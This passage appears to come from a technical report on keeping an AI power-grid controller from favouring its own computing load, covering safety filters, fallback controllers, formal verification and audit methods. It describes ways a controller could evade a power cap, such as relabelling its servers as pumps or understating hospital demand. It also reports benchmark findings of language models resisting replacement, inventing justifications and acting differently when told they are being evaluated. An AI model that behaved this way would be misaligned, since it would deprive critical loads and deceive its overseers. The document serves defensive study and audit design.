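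Malik concludes that the filter and the two-level policy are both essential, but the results support this only in part. The outage test did not include a two-level policy without a filter. The filter blocked an average of only 0.25 actions per run for the two-level policy, so the policy might have performed nearly as well without it. On the larger grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, including the plain policy with no filter, so that test was too easy to show that either the filter or the two-level policy was essential.

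The paper also seems unfinished. It gives the larger grid 118 buses but elsewhere says it has 59 lines, though connecting 118 buses takes at least 117, and it still contains a note about inserting the charts. The results are encouraging for filters that prevent overloads, but another team should repeat them before a utility relies on them. A filter that checks only line loadings would also let the computing site take its full 2 MW.

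Another weakness, which Malik acknowledges, is that the filter looks only one step ahead. An action can break no limit now and still make a later failure unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, a controller that drains the town's battery in the afternoon breaks no rule until the hospital needs the power that night. A filter for the town would therefore have to simulate the rest of the emergency, or at least keep a minimum charge in the battery.

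### A simpler controller in reserve

The *Simplex* design is older and replaces the whole controller instead of correcting single actions. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first wanted it for testing complicated new controllers where mistakes would be dangerous. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple, trusted controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor can return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable again.

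For the town, the trusted controller could be a small program that follows the ranked list and runs on its own battery. The monitor would hand control to it whenever the main controller drew more than 0.1 MW while the hospital or the pumps were short of power. This avoids part of the shutdown problem, because the main controller no longer chooses whether to hand over control.

The monitor has to switch early enough for the trusted controller to recover. Suppose the trusted controller needs two hours to restart the pumps. The taps will keep running only if the town's tanks hold at least two hours of water at the handover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) work on this problem for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The more cautiously engineers estimate the range of conditions from which the trusted controller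 can recover, the sooner the monitor has to switch and the less use they get from the better controller. Filters avoid this but can make a system *chatter*, or switch rapidly back and forth.

The trusted controller should also differ from the main one. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is a software fault in every identical copy. The town's equivalent would be a shared list of loads. If the list marks the whole computing site as critical, the controller, the filter and the trusted controller will all approve 2 MW.

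### A separate power supply

Wiring can enforce the cap without software. The utility would put the control function on one circuit and the site's other computers on another, with a separate meter for each. Only the utility's operators or its protection relays could switch the second circuit, so the controller could not restore power to those computers.

The first circuit can have a physical limit too. At 400 volts, a three-phase breaker rated at 160 amps allows about 0.11 MW and tolerates modest overloads for a while. If the control function draws more than that, the breaker cuts it off completely. A battery on that circuit could cover short peaks, and the fallback would have to be ready in case the breaker trips.

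A physical limit works even if the objective, the network model or the software is wrong, or if false readings cause a filter to fail. But it is inflexible, so if a software update doubles the power needed for control, somebody has to visit the site and refit the circuit. A physical limit also suits a controller with its own building better than one in a large data centre, where the controller's work may move between thousands of machines.

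### Ways around the cap

Even if engineers have proved that the filter enforces a cap on direct draw, the controller could still take more power in several indirect ways. The simplest is to change what counts as its own load. A controller that can edit the list of loads could list its surplus servers as pumping equipment. A language-model agent with access to a cloud account could move its extra computing to another building in the town, where the meter would record it as ordinary commercial demand. The list should therefore be read-only for the controller, and the cap should cover computing that the controller starts elsewhere on the network.

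A controller could also obscure a shortage by understating the demand of critical loads. If it records the hospital's demand as 3 MW and the pumps' as zero, no critical load appears to be short, and 2 MW is left for the site. This could happen unintentionally, because a filter that uses recent meter readings would estimate zero demand for a pump that has no power. Demand figures for critical loads should come from the loads' operators or from a list that engineers drew up before the emergency.

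Excessive use of storage is harder to detect because the controller can reserve energy without drawing it. Suppose the town's shared battery holds 5 MWh and the controller reserves all of it for its own essential load. Running the control function for 24 hours takes 2.4 MWh. The other 2.6 MWh could cover the pumps' shortfall of 1.1 MW for more than two hours, but the site's meter would show only the permitted 0.1 MW. The cap should therefore also limit reserved energy to the essential load multiplied by the number of hours the operators expect the emergency to last.

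Engineers probably can't list every such route, particularly for an agent that can run commands. The cap also doesn't change the controller's incentive to stay on, so training would favour any way around the cap that the simulator allows. Crediting the controller with what the fallback delivers removes that incentive. The two measures work best together, since the cap still holds if the engineers have misjudged the fallback.

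## What formal verification can and cannot prove

Engineers who cap a controller's own load will want the cap to hold in every emergency, including those they didn't think to test. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property in every case that a model of the system allows, whereas testing covers only the cases that somebody runs. If a controller breaks its cap in one situation in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing the fault. Formal verification would not miss it, provided the model includes that situation.

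### Two properties to prove

The cap holds the controller's own load to 0.1 MW while the hospital or the pumps are short of power. Let X be the set of network states that engineers want to cover, and let h(x), p(x) and c(x) be the supplies to the hospital, the pumps and the own load in state x. In logic, with ⇒ for "implies", the cap is:

for every x in X: (h(x) < 4 or p(x) < 2) ⇒ c(x) ≤ 0.1

A single allocation can disprove this, such as one that gives the hospital 3 MW and the computing site 2 MW.

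The cap no longer applies once the hospital and the pumps have all they need, so milder shortages require another property. Suppose a building across the road runs ordinary computing jobs that draw 1.9 MW, as much as the controller's surplus load, and that the two loads have the same priority. The *swap property* is that if these loads exchange identities, their allocations must exchange too. Let a(x) be the power for whichever load has the label "surplus own load", b(x) the power for the one labelled "ordinary load", and x′ the same state with the labels exchanged:

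for every x in X: a(x′) = b(x) and b(x′) = a(x)

This means that each building gets the same power whichever label it has.

With 14 MW of supply, 1.9 MW remains for the two buildings after everyone else has been served. Suppose the controller's building gets all of it. The controller may be biased, or the line to the other building may be damaged. To find out, engineers have to run the same case with the buildings' labels exchanged. If the power stays with the same building, the label made no difference. If it moves with the label "surplus own load", the controller favours itself. Neither run breaks a rule on its own, so the proof has to compare pairs of runs. Computer scientists call a property that relates multiple runs a *hyperproperty*, a term that *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) traces to a 2010 paper by Clarkson and Schneider.

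The ranking is still needed alongside the swap property, because a controller that powered both buildings while the homes were dark would satisfy that property. Hiding the label from the controller doesn't guarantee the property, because a trained network might recognise its own building from its location or cooling demand. The swap therefore has to cover every input that reveals which building is the controller's own.

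### Turning a neural network into equations

Many neural networks consist of simple units, or neurons, that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output either that sum or zero, whichever is larger. A policy with only one neuron could be

u = max(0, 2 − 2s)

where s is the unmet critical load and u is the controller's own draw, both in MW. The site draws 2 MW when there is no shortage and less as the shortage grows. Since the hospital and the pumps need 6 MW together, s lies between 0 and 6.

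A solver for linear equations can't handle the "max" directly. Engineers therefore add a variable r that must be either 0 or 1, which turns the policy into a *mixed-integer linear program*:

u ≥ 0

u ≥ 2 − 2s

u ≤ 2r

u ≤ 2 − 2s + 10(1 − r)

If r is 1, the second and fourth lines force u to equal 2 − 2s. If r is 0, the first and third lines force u to be 0, which the second line allows only when s is at least 1. The constants 2 and 10 come from the range of s, over which 2 − 2s stays between −10 and 2.

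To prove the cap for every s from 1 to 6, the solver finds the largest possible u in that range. With r = 1, the largest value is 0, at s = 1. With r = 0, u is always 0. The controller's own draw therefore never exceeds 0.1 MW, and checking these two values of r covers all the infinitely many shortages in the range. Engineers can also pose this as a *satisfiability problem*, by asking whether any s in the range makes u greater than 0.1. The cap holds if no such s exists; otherwise, the solver returns one as a counterexample.

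In a larger network, each neuron adds constraints and another variable like r. A network with three layers of 50 neurons has 150 such variables, which can take more than 10⁴⁵ combinations of values. Solvers rule out most combinations by calculating bounds. For example, when s is between 1 and 6, the value of 2 − 2s is between −10 and 0, so the neuron outputs zero and the solver doesn't need to try r = 1. The fastest tools carry such bounds through the whole network and split a problem into smaller cases only when the bounds are too loose to settle it. If a tool runs out of time before settling the problem, it returns "unknown".

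### A proof for the wrong range

The proof is correct for shortages of at least 1 MW, but the same policy breaks the cap for every shortage below 0.95 MW. When the shortage is 0.5 MW, it takes 1 MW, ten times the cap. Engineers who tested only shortages in whole megawatts would also have missed this. The proof is of little use if most shortages are below 1 MW, and engineers cannot tell from the mathematics alone that its range is too narrow.

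A severe shortage can also turn into a mild one from one step to the next. Suppose supply is 5.6 MW, a battery runs the control function, and the hospital and the pumps get whatever the site doesn't draw. At a shortage of 0.5 MW, the site takes 1 MW, which raises the shortage to 1.4 MW. At the next step the site takes nothing, and the shortage falls to 0.4 MW. The site then takes 1.2 MW and continues to alternate between 0 and 1.2 MW. With 5 MW of supply, the site's draw settles at zero, so a replay of that storm would reveal no lasting fault.

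*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) concludes that checking the network alone is not enough to verify such policies, because correctness depends on how the policy and its surroundings affect each other over time. For the town, X should therefore contain sequences of steps at every level of supply, which makes the verification problem much larger.

In any shortage of 1 MW or more, this policy draws no power, not even the 0.1 MW that the control function needs. Without a battery, the controller would switch itself off and still satisfy the cap. Engineers would have to prove separately that either the control function has power or the fallback has taken over.

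### Proofs about pairs of runs

Most methods for hyperproperties come from research on fairness, where a network's decision about a person should not depend on a sensitive attribute such as race. A counterexample is a pair of inputs, as with the swap property. *CertiFair* (2022) joins two copies of the network into a *product network*, so that each pair becomes a single input and ordinary verification tools can search for a counterexample. In the town, one copy would receive state x and the other would receive the same state with the labels exchanged. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) adds small auxiliary networks that specify which inputs to compare and which outputs are acceptable.

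Two copies have twice as many neurons, so 150 yes-or-no variables become 300. Bounds also become less informative. If both copies of the one-neuron policy receive the same input s, their outputs are always equal. But a tool that bounds each copy separately finds only that each output lies between 0 and 2, and therefore that their difference lies between −2 and 2. To prove that the difference is zero, the tool has to keep track of the shared input.

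*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports fairness proofs for two small networks that classify people from census data, one with layers of 16 and 8 neurons and the other with a single layer of 50. The tool certified that changing only the sensitive attribute would not change the result for 89% of the people with the first network and 87% with the second, in less than a second each. When the other features could also vary slightly, the rates fell to 22% and 27% at the widest variation tested.

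These certificates apply to particular people. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) notes that such local checks can't establish a property of the whole network, and presents a method for searching over all pairs of inputs. A utility would need this global check because the next storm won't exactly match a past one.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the previous standard format for verification problems couldn't describe properties that involve applying one network several times. Its successor, released in 2026, was designed to remove this limitation.

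### Neural networks on power grids

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented the first formal guarantees for neural networks in power systems, as far as they knew. The networks classified operating points, such as combinations of generator outputs, as safe or unsafe, but did not control anything. "Safe" meant, among other things, that the grid could withstand the loss of a line. The researchers proved that the classification could not change within certain regions of operating points.

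The network for a grid with 9 buses had three layers of 50 neurons. Finding such a region around a given point took 5.5 seconds on average on a laptop. Retraining the network with 80% of its weights set to zero cut this to 0.3 seconds and lowered accuracy only from 98.3% to 97.8%. The network for a grid with 162 buses had four layers of 100 neurons. The solver had no answer after 50 minutes for the full network but took about 22 seconds for the one with fewer connections.

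A proof of how a neural network classifies a region does not show that the classification is correct. On the 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis calculated how far all the inputs could rise from their minimum before the network might call the grid unsafe. For the reduced network, this was 32.7% of the inputs' range, but they estimated by sampling that the grid itself was safe only up to about 31.7%. The proof was correct, so the network was certain to classify some unsafe points as safe.

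More recent work verifies networks that output settings for the whole grid. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks to imitate a solver that finds the cheapest way to run the generators. The grids had 57 to 793 buses, and the networks had three layers of 75 to 250 neurons. For each limit on the grid, a verification tool ran for up to 100 or 300 seconds to bound the worst possible violation. The researchers also trained a second version of each network with a rougher form of these bounds in the training penalty.

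The table shows results on the 793-bus grid for networks that predict voltages everywhere. The figures are *per unit*, meaning multiples of a fixed reference value. Reactive power is the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage but does no useful work.

| Limit | Training | Worst violation in 5,000 tests | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators' active power | Ordinary | 0.75 | 3,820 |
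| | With bounds | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Generators' reactive power | Ordinary | 0.39 | 3,559 |
| | With bounds | 0.54 | 6.72 |
| Voltage | Ordinary | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| | With bounds | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the two numbers in each row. If the reference for power is the customary 100 MW, a violation of 3,820 would be nearly 30 times the whole grid's normal load, so that bound is probably very loose. Giraud and colleagues attribute the high values to the time limits and the tool's approximations. Including bounds in the training reduced the proven maximum for active power about 800-fold, while the worst test result barely changed. The training clearly made the network easier to verify, but how much it improved the network's real worst behaviour is less certain, because nobody knows how bad the ordinary network could be.

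Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first complete verification of all operating limits for large networks of this kind, meaning that they obtained a bound for every limit, not that the networks always stay within the limits. However, on the 57-bus grid they did prove that the improved voltage network never overloads a line. The proofs cover every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their normal maximum. When the researchers narrowed this range, the bounds for networks that predict generator settings directly fell nearly to zero. Narrowing the range strengthens the guarantee but covers fewer situations, and even the full range excludes a town that has lost most of its supply.

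Tumlin and colleagues extended verification to networks that take the grid's layout as part of their input. They tested three designs on a 24-bus grid, using ten cases for each design, and call this a demonstration of feasibility. All these studies concern voltages, power flows or generator limits, so none shows whether a network would divert electricity from a hospital to its own computers.

Systems too large to verify can sometimes be given a weaker, statistical guarantee. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) offers such a certificate for the actions of any controller, with tests that include a grid of 1,354 buses. The certificate limits how often the loss of a single component would overload a line among the cases it screens. Like a limit on the probability of harm, it doesn't rule out a disaster in one of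 the remaining cases.

### How far to trust the tools

Ladner and colleagues report on a 2026 competition between verification tools, whose problems included neural networks that predict power flows and have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters. The winning tool solved 3,164 problems in the main track, and the organisers counted one of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The fourth-placed tool had 94 such results. A utility should therefore run at least two independent tools. A better safeguard, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is for tools to produce a proof of every property they claim holds, so that a separate program could check it.

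Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network proved to stay barely within a limit might slightly exceed it in operation. For the town, engineers could prove that the policy's output stays within 0.09 MW and leave the rest of the 0.1 MW as a margin, if the control function can run on 0.09 MW.

### Controllers in water and industrial plants

Verification has a stronger record for the simple programs that control pumps and valves. These run on *programmable logic controllers*, small industrial computers that read sensors and operate equipment. A water tank's controller may only have to distinguish between a few water levels. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), for example, models a simplified six-stage treatment plant in which the first tank's controller checks for three levels and switches the pumps accordingly.

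Even short programs can be unsafe. *HyPLC* (2019) translated the existing control program of a water treatment testbed into a model that combines the program's steps with equations for the flow of water. The proof tool KeYmaera X showed that the program was unsafe. The model placed no limits on flow rates, and the program's conditions for operating the equipment did not enforce any. The researchers then verified a corrected model and generated new control code from it.

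Suppose a tank holds 100 cubic metres, and its controller checks the level once a minute and closes the inlet valve if the level has reached 95. The tank can't overflow if it fills by at most 5 cubic metres a minute. If it fills by 8, the level could be 94 at one check and pass 100 before the next. The program is the same in both cases, so a proof that the tank can't overflow must also assume a limit on the flow.

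CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses programmable logic controllers in safety systems and has built a tool that automatically translates their programs into mathematical models. *PLCverif* (2022) says engineers don't check programs this way more widely because the models are difficult to write and many real programs have too many possible states to search. A plant with 50 valves that are each open or closed has about 10¹⁵ combinations, even without counting water levels. The tool therefore simplifies the models where it can.

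### Verifying the filter instead of the language model

Language models are far beyond what these methods can currently handle. The 2026 competition included two image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind most language models. The classifiers had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Tumlin and colleagues say their tool can't yet handle transformers or models that generate text piece by piece, though they have begun work on transformers.

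Besides size, another obstacle is describing the possible inputs. Engineers can describe shortages as a range of megawatts, but they have no comparable way to describe every message that operators might type in an emergency. A message of 100 word fragments, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. Most are nonsense, and picking out the sensible ones would require an understanding of language.

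A safety filter that checks the model's proposals is much easier to verify. Its rule for the cap could be:

if the proposal gives h < 4 or p < 2, set c to the smaller of the proposed value and 0.1

The proof has two cases. If the proposal leaves a critical load short, the filter limits the controller's own load to 0.1 MW; otherwise, the cap doesn't apply. These cases cover every possible proposal, whether it comes from a solver, a language model or an attacker, so the proof remains valid when the vendor replaces the model. It depends on the filter being the only route to the switches, because an agent with a second way to send commands could bypass it.

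The filter can enforce the cap because it can detect a violation from a single proposal. Detecting a violation of the swap property takes two runs, so the filter can't enforce that property in the same way. To guarantee the swap property, a small trusted program would have to set the two loads' shares itself, using a formula that ignores which load belongs to the controller. The language model could still explain the situation to operators or suggest how to repair the network.

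Researchers can also build the correction into a neural network. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) combines trained networks with final layers that repair or complete their output to meet the constraints. For power networks, Giraud and colleagues note that operators can hold generator settings within their limits, but that voltages and line flows result from those settings and need stronger guarantees. The controller's own load is more like a generator setting, because a filter or a breaker can limit it directly.

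### What a proof takes for granted

A proof cannot establish that the priorities are right. If engineers left the pumps out of the condition for the cap, a verifier would correctly report that the cap holds even when the controller took the pumps' power. It also would not detect an inflated figure in place of 0.1 MW.

A proof about the controller or the filter also relies on correct load labels. If the list of loads records surplus servers as pumping equipment, their power will not count as the controller's own load in either proof.

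Finally, somebody has to supply an accurate model of the physical network. In the water treatment example, the missing fact was the flow rate. On a power grid, it could be that a breaker has jammed shut, so the site draws 2 MW after the filter has ordered 0.1 MW. Sensors can fail too, and a filter that receives a false reading of 4 MW for the hospital will not apply the cap. In two of their case studies, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis judged safety with a simplified, linear model of power flow, so even a neural network that agreed with it perfectly would have inherited its errors.

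Engineers can check some of these assumptions while the controller is running. A separate meter on the computing site would reveal the jammed breaker, and an inspection would find the servers listed as pumps. But no measurement can show whether a town's priorities are right, such as supplying its pumps before its homes.

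## Auditing and monitoring a running controller

To find out whether a controller favoured its own load, an auditor has to reconstruct what the controller knew, what else it could have done and which priorities applied at the time. Ordinary control-room records of switch positions and power flows cover only part of this. For example, they would show that pumps had no power, but not whether power could have reached them.

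### What the log must contain

| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Measurements, with the time each one arrived | Shows what the controller had reason to believe |
| Load labels | Show which megawatts counted as own load |
| Priorities in force | Give the ranking at the time, including temporary changes |
| Rejected alternatives | Show whether a better allocation was available |
| Own draw, from a separate meter | Gives the figure to compare with the permitted share |
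| Every change to the objective | Shows who changed what, and when |

The rejected alternatives are most useful when a safety filter is working well. If the filter had to cut the site's share from 2 MW to 0.1 MW in every storm, the site's meter readings would look normal, even though only the filter was keeping the pumps running. For a solver, the log should also hold the runner-up allocations and their scores. For a language-model agent, it should hold the options the agent sent to its tools, because its written explanation may not give its real reasons.

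The record of changes has to cover everything that affects the objective, including the points per MWh, the cap on the controller's own load, any instructions to a language model and the software version. If somebody raised the site's label from 0 to 12 points for one night and then restored it, the current settings would look correct. A trained policy has no table of points to inspect, so the utility has to keep a copy of each version it installs. This is harder if the vendor runs the model on its own computers, because the vendor may update or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat a decision.

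Auditors also need to know what the operators did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss many serious failures, which come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out. If an operator approved 2 MW for the site, an auditor needs to know what the screen showed and how long the operator had to decide.

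Current official advice covers some of this. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, concerns AI in the computers that run physical equipment. It recommends logging timestamps, inputs and outputs, and giving the AI system its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, an auditor might not be able to tell whether the controller or an operator switched the site's surplus load back on. CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving outside systems permanent access to it. An auditor's copy of the log could be sent this way to a machine where the controller can add entries but not edit or delete them.

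### Recomputing an allocation without names

With such a log, an auditor can work out what a past allocation should have been and compare it with what happened:

1. Choose a shortage and rebuild the controller's inputs as they stood when it decided, without later corrections.
2. Replace every load's name with a code. Split the computing site into two entries, 0.1 MW for the control function and 1.9 MW for the surplus. Keep each entry's demand, priority and place on the network, and remove its owner and purpose.
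3. Use a separate program to find the allocation that the ranking requires.
4. Restore the names and compare the result with the metered allocation.

If the controller gave its site 2 MW on the storm-damaged network, the comparison looks like this:

| Load | Recomputed (MW) | Metered (MW) | Difference (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control function | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hospital | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Pumps | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
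| Homes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surplus own load | 0 | 1.9 | +1.9 |

The last row shows the excess, and the hospital and pump rows show what lost power because of it. Together, these rows show that the allocation meets both conditions for being self-serving.

A program that follows the ranking ignores names. The codes matter when people have to judge, for example, whether a damaged line could have carried more power. An engineer who knows that the line leads to the vendor's own building might judge this differently.

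The audit reconstructs the inputs the controller had at the time of each decision, so it does not flag decisions that only later readings show to be wrong. If a generator fails just after the controller has switched its whole site back on, the audit shows a discrepancy only if the site is still drawing 2 MW after the new readings have arrived.

This audit takes the logged inputs as given, so it cannot detect false ones. If the controller recorded the pumps' demand as zero, the recomputed allocation would also leave them without power. Similarly, if the controller ran down the town's battery before the storm, an audit that starts when the storm hits takes the empty battery as given. The auditor can start from the previous afternoon instead, but then has to simulate how the network would have behaved under different decisions.

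Recomputation also can't detect bias in how the controller breaks ties. With 14 MW of supply, the last 1.9 MW could go either to the controller's surplus load or to the equally ranked computing jobs across the road. The ranking permits either choice, so a controller that always picked its own site would pass every recomputation.

### The swap test

The *swap test* exchanges the identities of the own load and a comparable load to see whether the allocation follows the identity. Auditors run it on a copy of the controller, so it never touches the switches:

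1. Take a logged case in which only one of the two buildings could have all the power it wanted.
2. Run the copy and check that it reproduces the allocation in the log. If it doesn't, find out why before going further.
3. Exchange the labels and any other inputs that reveal which building houses the controller. Leave the supply, the lines and both demands unchanged.
4. Run the copy again and see which building gets the power.
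5. Repeat this for many cases.

If building A houses the controller and building B is across the road, each pair of runs has one of four results.

| First run | After the exchange | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A gets the power | A gets the power | The label made no difference |
| B gets the power | B gets the power | The label made no difference |
| A gets the power | B gets the power | The choice favoured the own load |
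| B gets the power | A gets the power | The choice disfavoured the own load |

A single pair can mislead when the controller's choices are partly random, as a language model's often are. A controller that flipped a coin for each choice would produce each row in a quarter of pairs. It would favour its own load as often as it disfavoured it, so the evidence of bias is the difference between how often the last two rows occur.

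The test covers only the cases that auditors run, unlike a formal proof of the swap property, but it works on software of any size, including language models. The choice of a comparable load also matters, because differences between loads may justify treating them differently. If building B can reduce its demand in steps and building A can only be fully on or off, the auditor has to exchange those characteristics too.

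### The Two-role Benchmark

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar comparison to decisions about replacing an AI system. In its Two-role Benchmark for Self-Preservation, a model reads the test scores of a company's current AI system and of a proposed replacement, then advises the company on which to use. It does this twice with the same scores, once as the current system and once as the replacement. The replacement always scores higher on average, by up to 5 percentage points.

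The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system, and installing the replacement when it plays the replacement. A cautious adviser could reasonably reject a tiny improvement because changing systems has costs, but those costs are the same whichever role the model plays, so its recommendation should not change with the role.

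The team tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios with varied wording. For six of the models, the paper gives all four results:

| Model | Keep the current system in both roles | Replace it in both roles | Favour own role | Favour the other role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.2% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.8% | 22.5% | 76.6% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 4.2% | 19.1% | 75.9% | 0.8% |
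| gpt-oss-20b | 2.9% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2.5% | 63.3% | 33.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 66.3% | 3.7% | 23.7% |

Random choice cannot explain the first five rows, because it would produce about as many answers against the model's own role as for it. According to the paper's abstract, most instruction-tuned models have rates above 60%, but only five of the 23 do. Twelve exceed 40%, including GPT-5.2-Chat at 61.3%.

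To help locate the bias, Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to compare the two systems as an outsider with no role. For most of the models they checked, choices made as the outsider matched those made as the replacement fairly well, but matched those made as the current system poorly. Mistral-Nemo and Qwen3-30B-Instruct, when acting as the current system, disagreed with their outsider choices more often than chance. So these models mainly resisted being replaced, rather than over-promoting themselves as replacements. They also invented reasons. In one example, a model acknowledged in its reasoning that the replacement was better on all four measures, then planned to mention stability and integration costs, which nobody had raised.

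Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preservation rate, but its recommendation still changed with its role in more than a quarter of scenarios, mostly against its own side. In a separate test with real model names and published scores, it accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including some with lower scores. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that safety training has made it too deferential. A grid controller that was too deferential might give up the 0.1 MW that runs the control function before the fallback was ready, so auditors should count errors against the controller's own operation as well as errors in its favour.

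The rates depend heavily on the setup. The rate for gpt-oss-20b was 37.9% when it reasoned at length and 69.8% when it reasoned briefly. Telling Qwen3-30B-Instruct to put the company's utility ahead of its personal interests reduced its rate from 76.6% to 48.3%, while telling it to be honest, helpful and harmless made no real difference. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2 points better and weakened as the gap grew. Swap tests on a power controller should therefore include many near-ties, where a biased choice is easiest to excuse.

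The benchmark measures what models recommend, but not why. A model told that it is the current system may be playing the part of an employee defending a job. That possibility would matter much less to a utility than to a theory of machine self-preservation, because the utility would get the same biased advice either way. A more serious limit is that the scenarios are about replacement and don't involve electricity. A utility would have to write its own version, with megawatts and a comparable building. It would also have to test the model it plans to install, since none of the 23 models tested is newer than 2025.

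Migliarini and colleagues warn against training models on the benchmark, because this could lower the score without removing the cause. Similarly, a vendor that has the test cases for a utility's swap tests can train the controller to pass them, so the auditor should keep some of them secret.

### How many shortages an audit needs

An auditor who has only the log of real shortages can compare how often each building got power. Suppose there were 40 shortages in which either building could have been served, and the controller served its own surplus load in 36 and the comparable load in 24. These shares are 90% and 60%, and the average is 75%. A standard test divides the difference by the variation that chance would produce:

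z = (0.90 − 0.60) / √(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 3.1

If the controller treated the buildings alike, a gap this large in favour of its own load would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand such comparisons.

With five shortages, the same kind of record is much weaker evidence. If the controller served its own load in all five and the other load in three, the shares are 100% and 60%, which is an even larger gap. But there were only two failures to serve a load, and the probability that both would fall on the other building by chance is

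(5 × 4) / (10 × 9) ≈ 0.22

An auditor could not accuse anybody on the strength of that.

Both calculations treat the two records as separate samples, although the buildings went through the same shortages. A stricter method counts only the shortages in which one building got power and the other didn't. In the large sample, the own load must have got power in 12 to 16 of these, and the other building in zero to four. The least suspicious combination is 16 and four. If each building were equally likely to get power, the own load would get it in 16 or more of 20 such shortages only about 0.6% of the time. In the small sample, there were two such shortages and the own load got power in both, which has a probability of 25% on the same assumption.

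A fair controller would produce five wins and no losses about 3% of the time, which many auditors would consider enough to investigate. If the other building loses power in 40% of shortages and the controller's own load never does, it takes 12 or 13 shortages on average to get five wins. At one serious shortage a year, that is more than a decade, and the vendor will have replaced the software many times by then. An auditor also can't reach five sooner by counting every five-minute decision in one storm, because those decisions are not independent and a single damaged line could determine all of them.

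Even 40 separate shortages would show only that the buildings fared differently. The cause could be that the building across the road is at the end of a weak line. The swap test can rule this out because both of its runs use the same lines. One well-documented shortage is enough to show, without statistics, that the controller broke the ranking if the site drew 2 MW while the pumps were idle and the power could have reached them.

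### Simulated shortages

Since real shortages are rare, auditors need simulated ones as well. If 1,000 simulated swaps produce 30 results that favour the controller's own load and ten that disfavour it, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, even though the bias affects only a few cases in a hundred. Too few real shortages would occur in the software's lifetime for auditors to detect such a small bias from them.

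However, the controller may behave differently in a simulation than in real operation. Real storms bring late readings, broken sensors and hurried messages from operators, which the simulator's designers may have left out. A language model may also act differently if it recognises that it is being tested. When Migliarini and colleagues added the sentence "This is an evaluation" to the prompt, Qwen3-30B-Thinking's self-preservation rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7%. The rate's standard deviation between runs was almost 15 percentage points, so the drop could be due to chance.

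In two models, the researchers also tried to suppress any awareness of being tested by altering the models' internal activity while they ran. If the models had been hiding a bias during tests, the rate should have risen. It didn't, which is mildly reassuring. Claude Haiku 4.5's low rate of 12.7% is harder to interpret because the researchers could not do the same with that model, and 42.6% of its outputs contained phrases such as "conflict of interest" or "self-interest".

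A utility could reduce the problem by running a second copy of the controller during real shortages. It would receive the live readings with the two buildings' labels swapped and would have no connection to the switches. The auditor would reset it to the real state of the network after each decision, because otherwise its record of who has power would soon differ from the meter readings. Since the readings would come from a real emergency, nothing obvious would mark the exercise as a test, provided that the copy's inputs look the same as the original's. The copy should run outside the damaged area, or the audit would take power from the pumps.

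### Measurements from another source

A monitor that uses the controller's own data can only confirm that the controller's actions fit the controller's estimate of the network. Suppose the controller estimates that the hospital is getting 4 MW, the pumps 0.9 MW and its own site 0.1 MW, while the true figures are 3, 0 and 2 MW. A monitor that reads the same estimate will find no violation, however well its rules are written. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, safety checks with independent measurements approved far fewer unsafe grid actions than checks that shared the controller's faulty evidence.

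For the town, independent evidence could come from meters that belong to the hospital and the water company and report over their own communication lines. If the meters show 3 MW for the hospital and zero for the water company, and the controller reports 0.1 MW for its site, then 1.9 MW of the 5 MW supply is unaccounted for. Comparing totals this way can't reveal a small excess, because lines lose some power and meters are slightly inaccurate. If these losses and inaccuracies add up to 0.2 MW, an extra 0.1 MW for the site would go undetected. A separate meter on the site would detect it.

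Two meters are not independent if both send their readings through a computer that the controller manages. Two monitoring programs that use the same list of loads are not independent either, so somebody has to check the list by visiting the buildings. The independent meters also need batteries to keep working in a storm. The monitor must treat a lost signal as missing data, not as zero demand.

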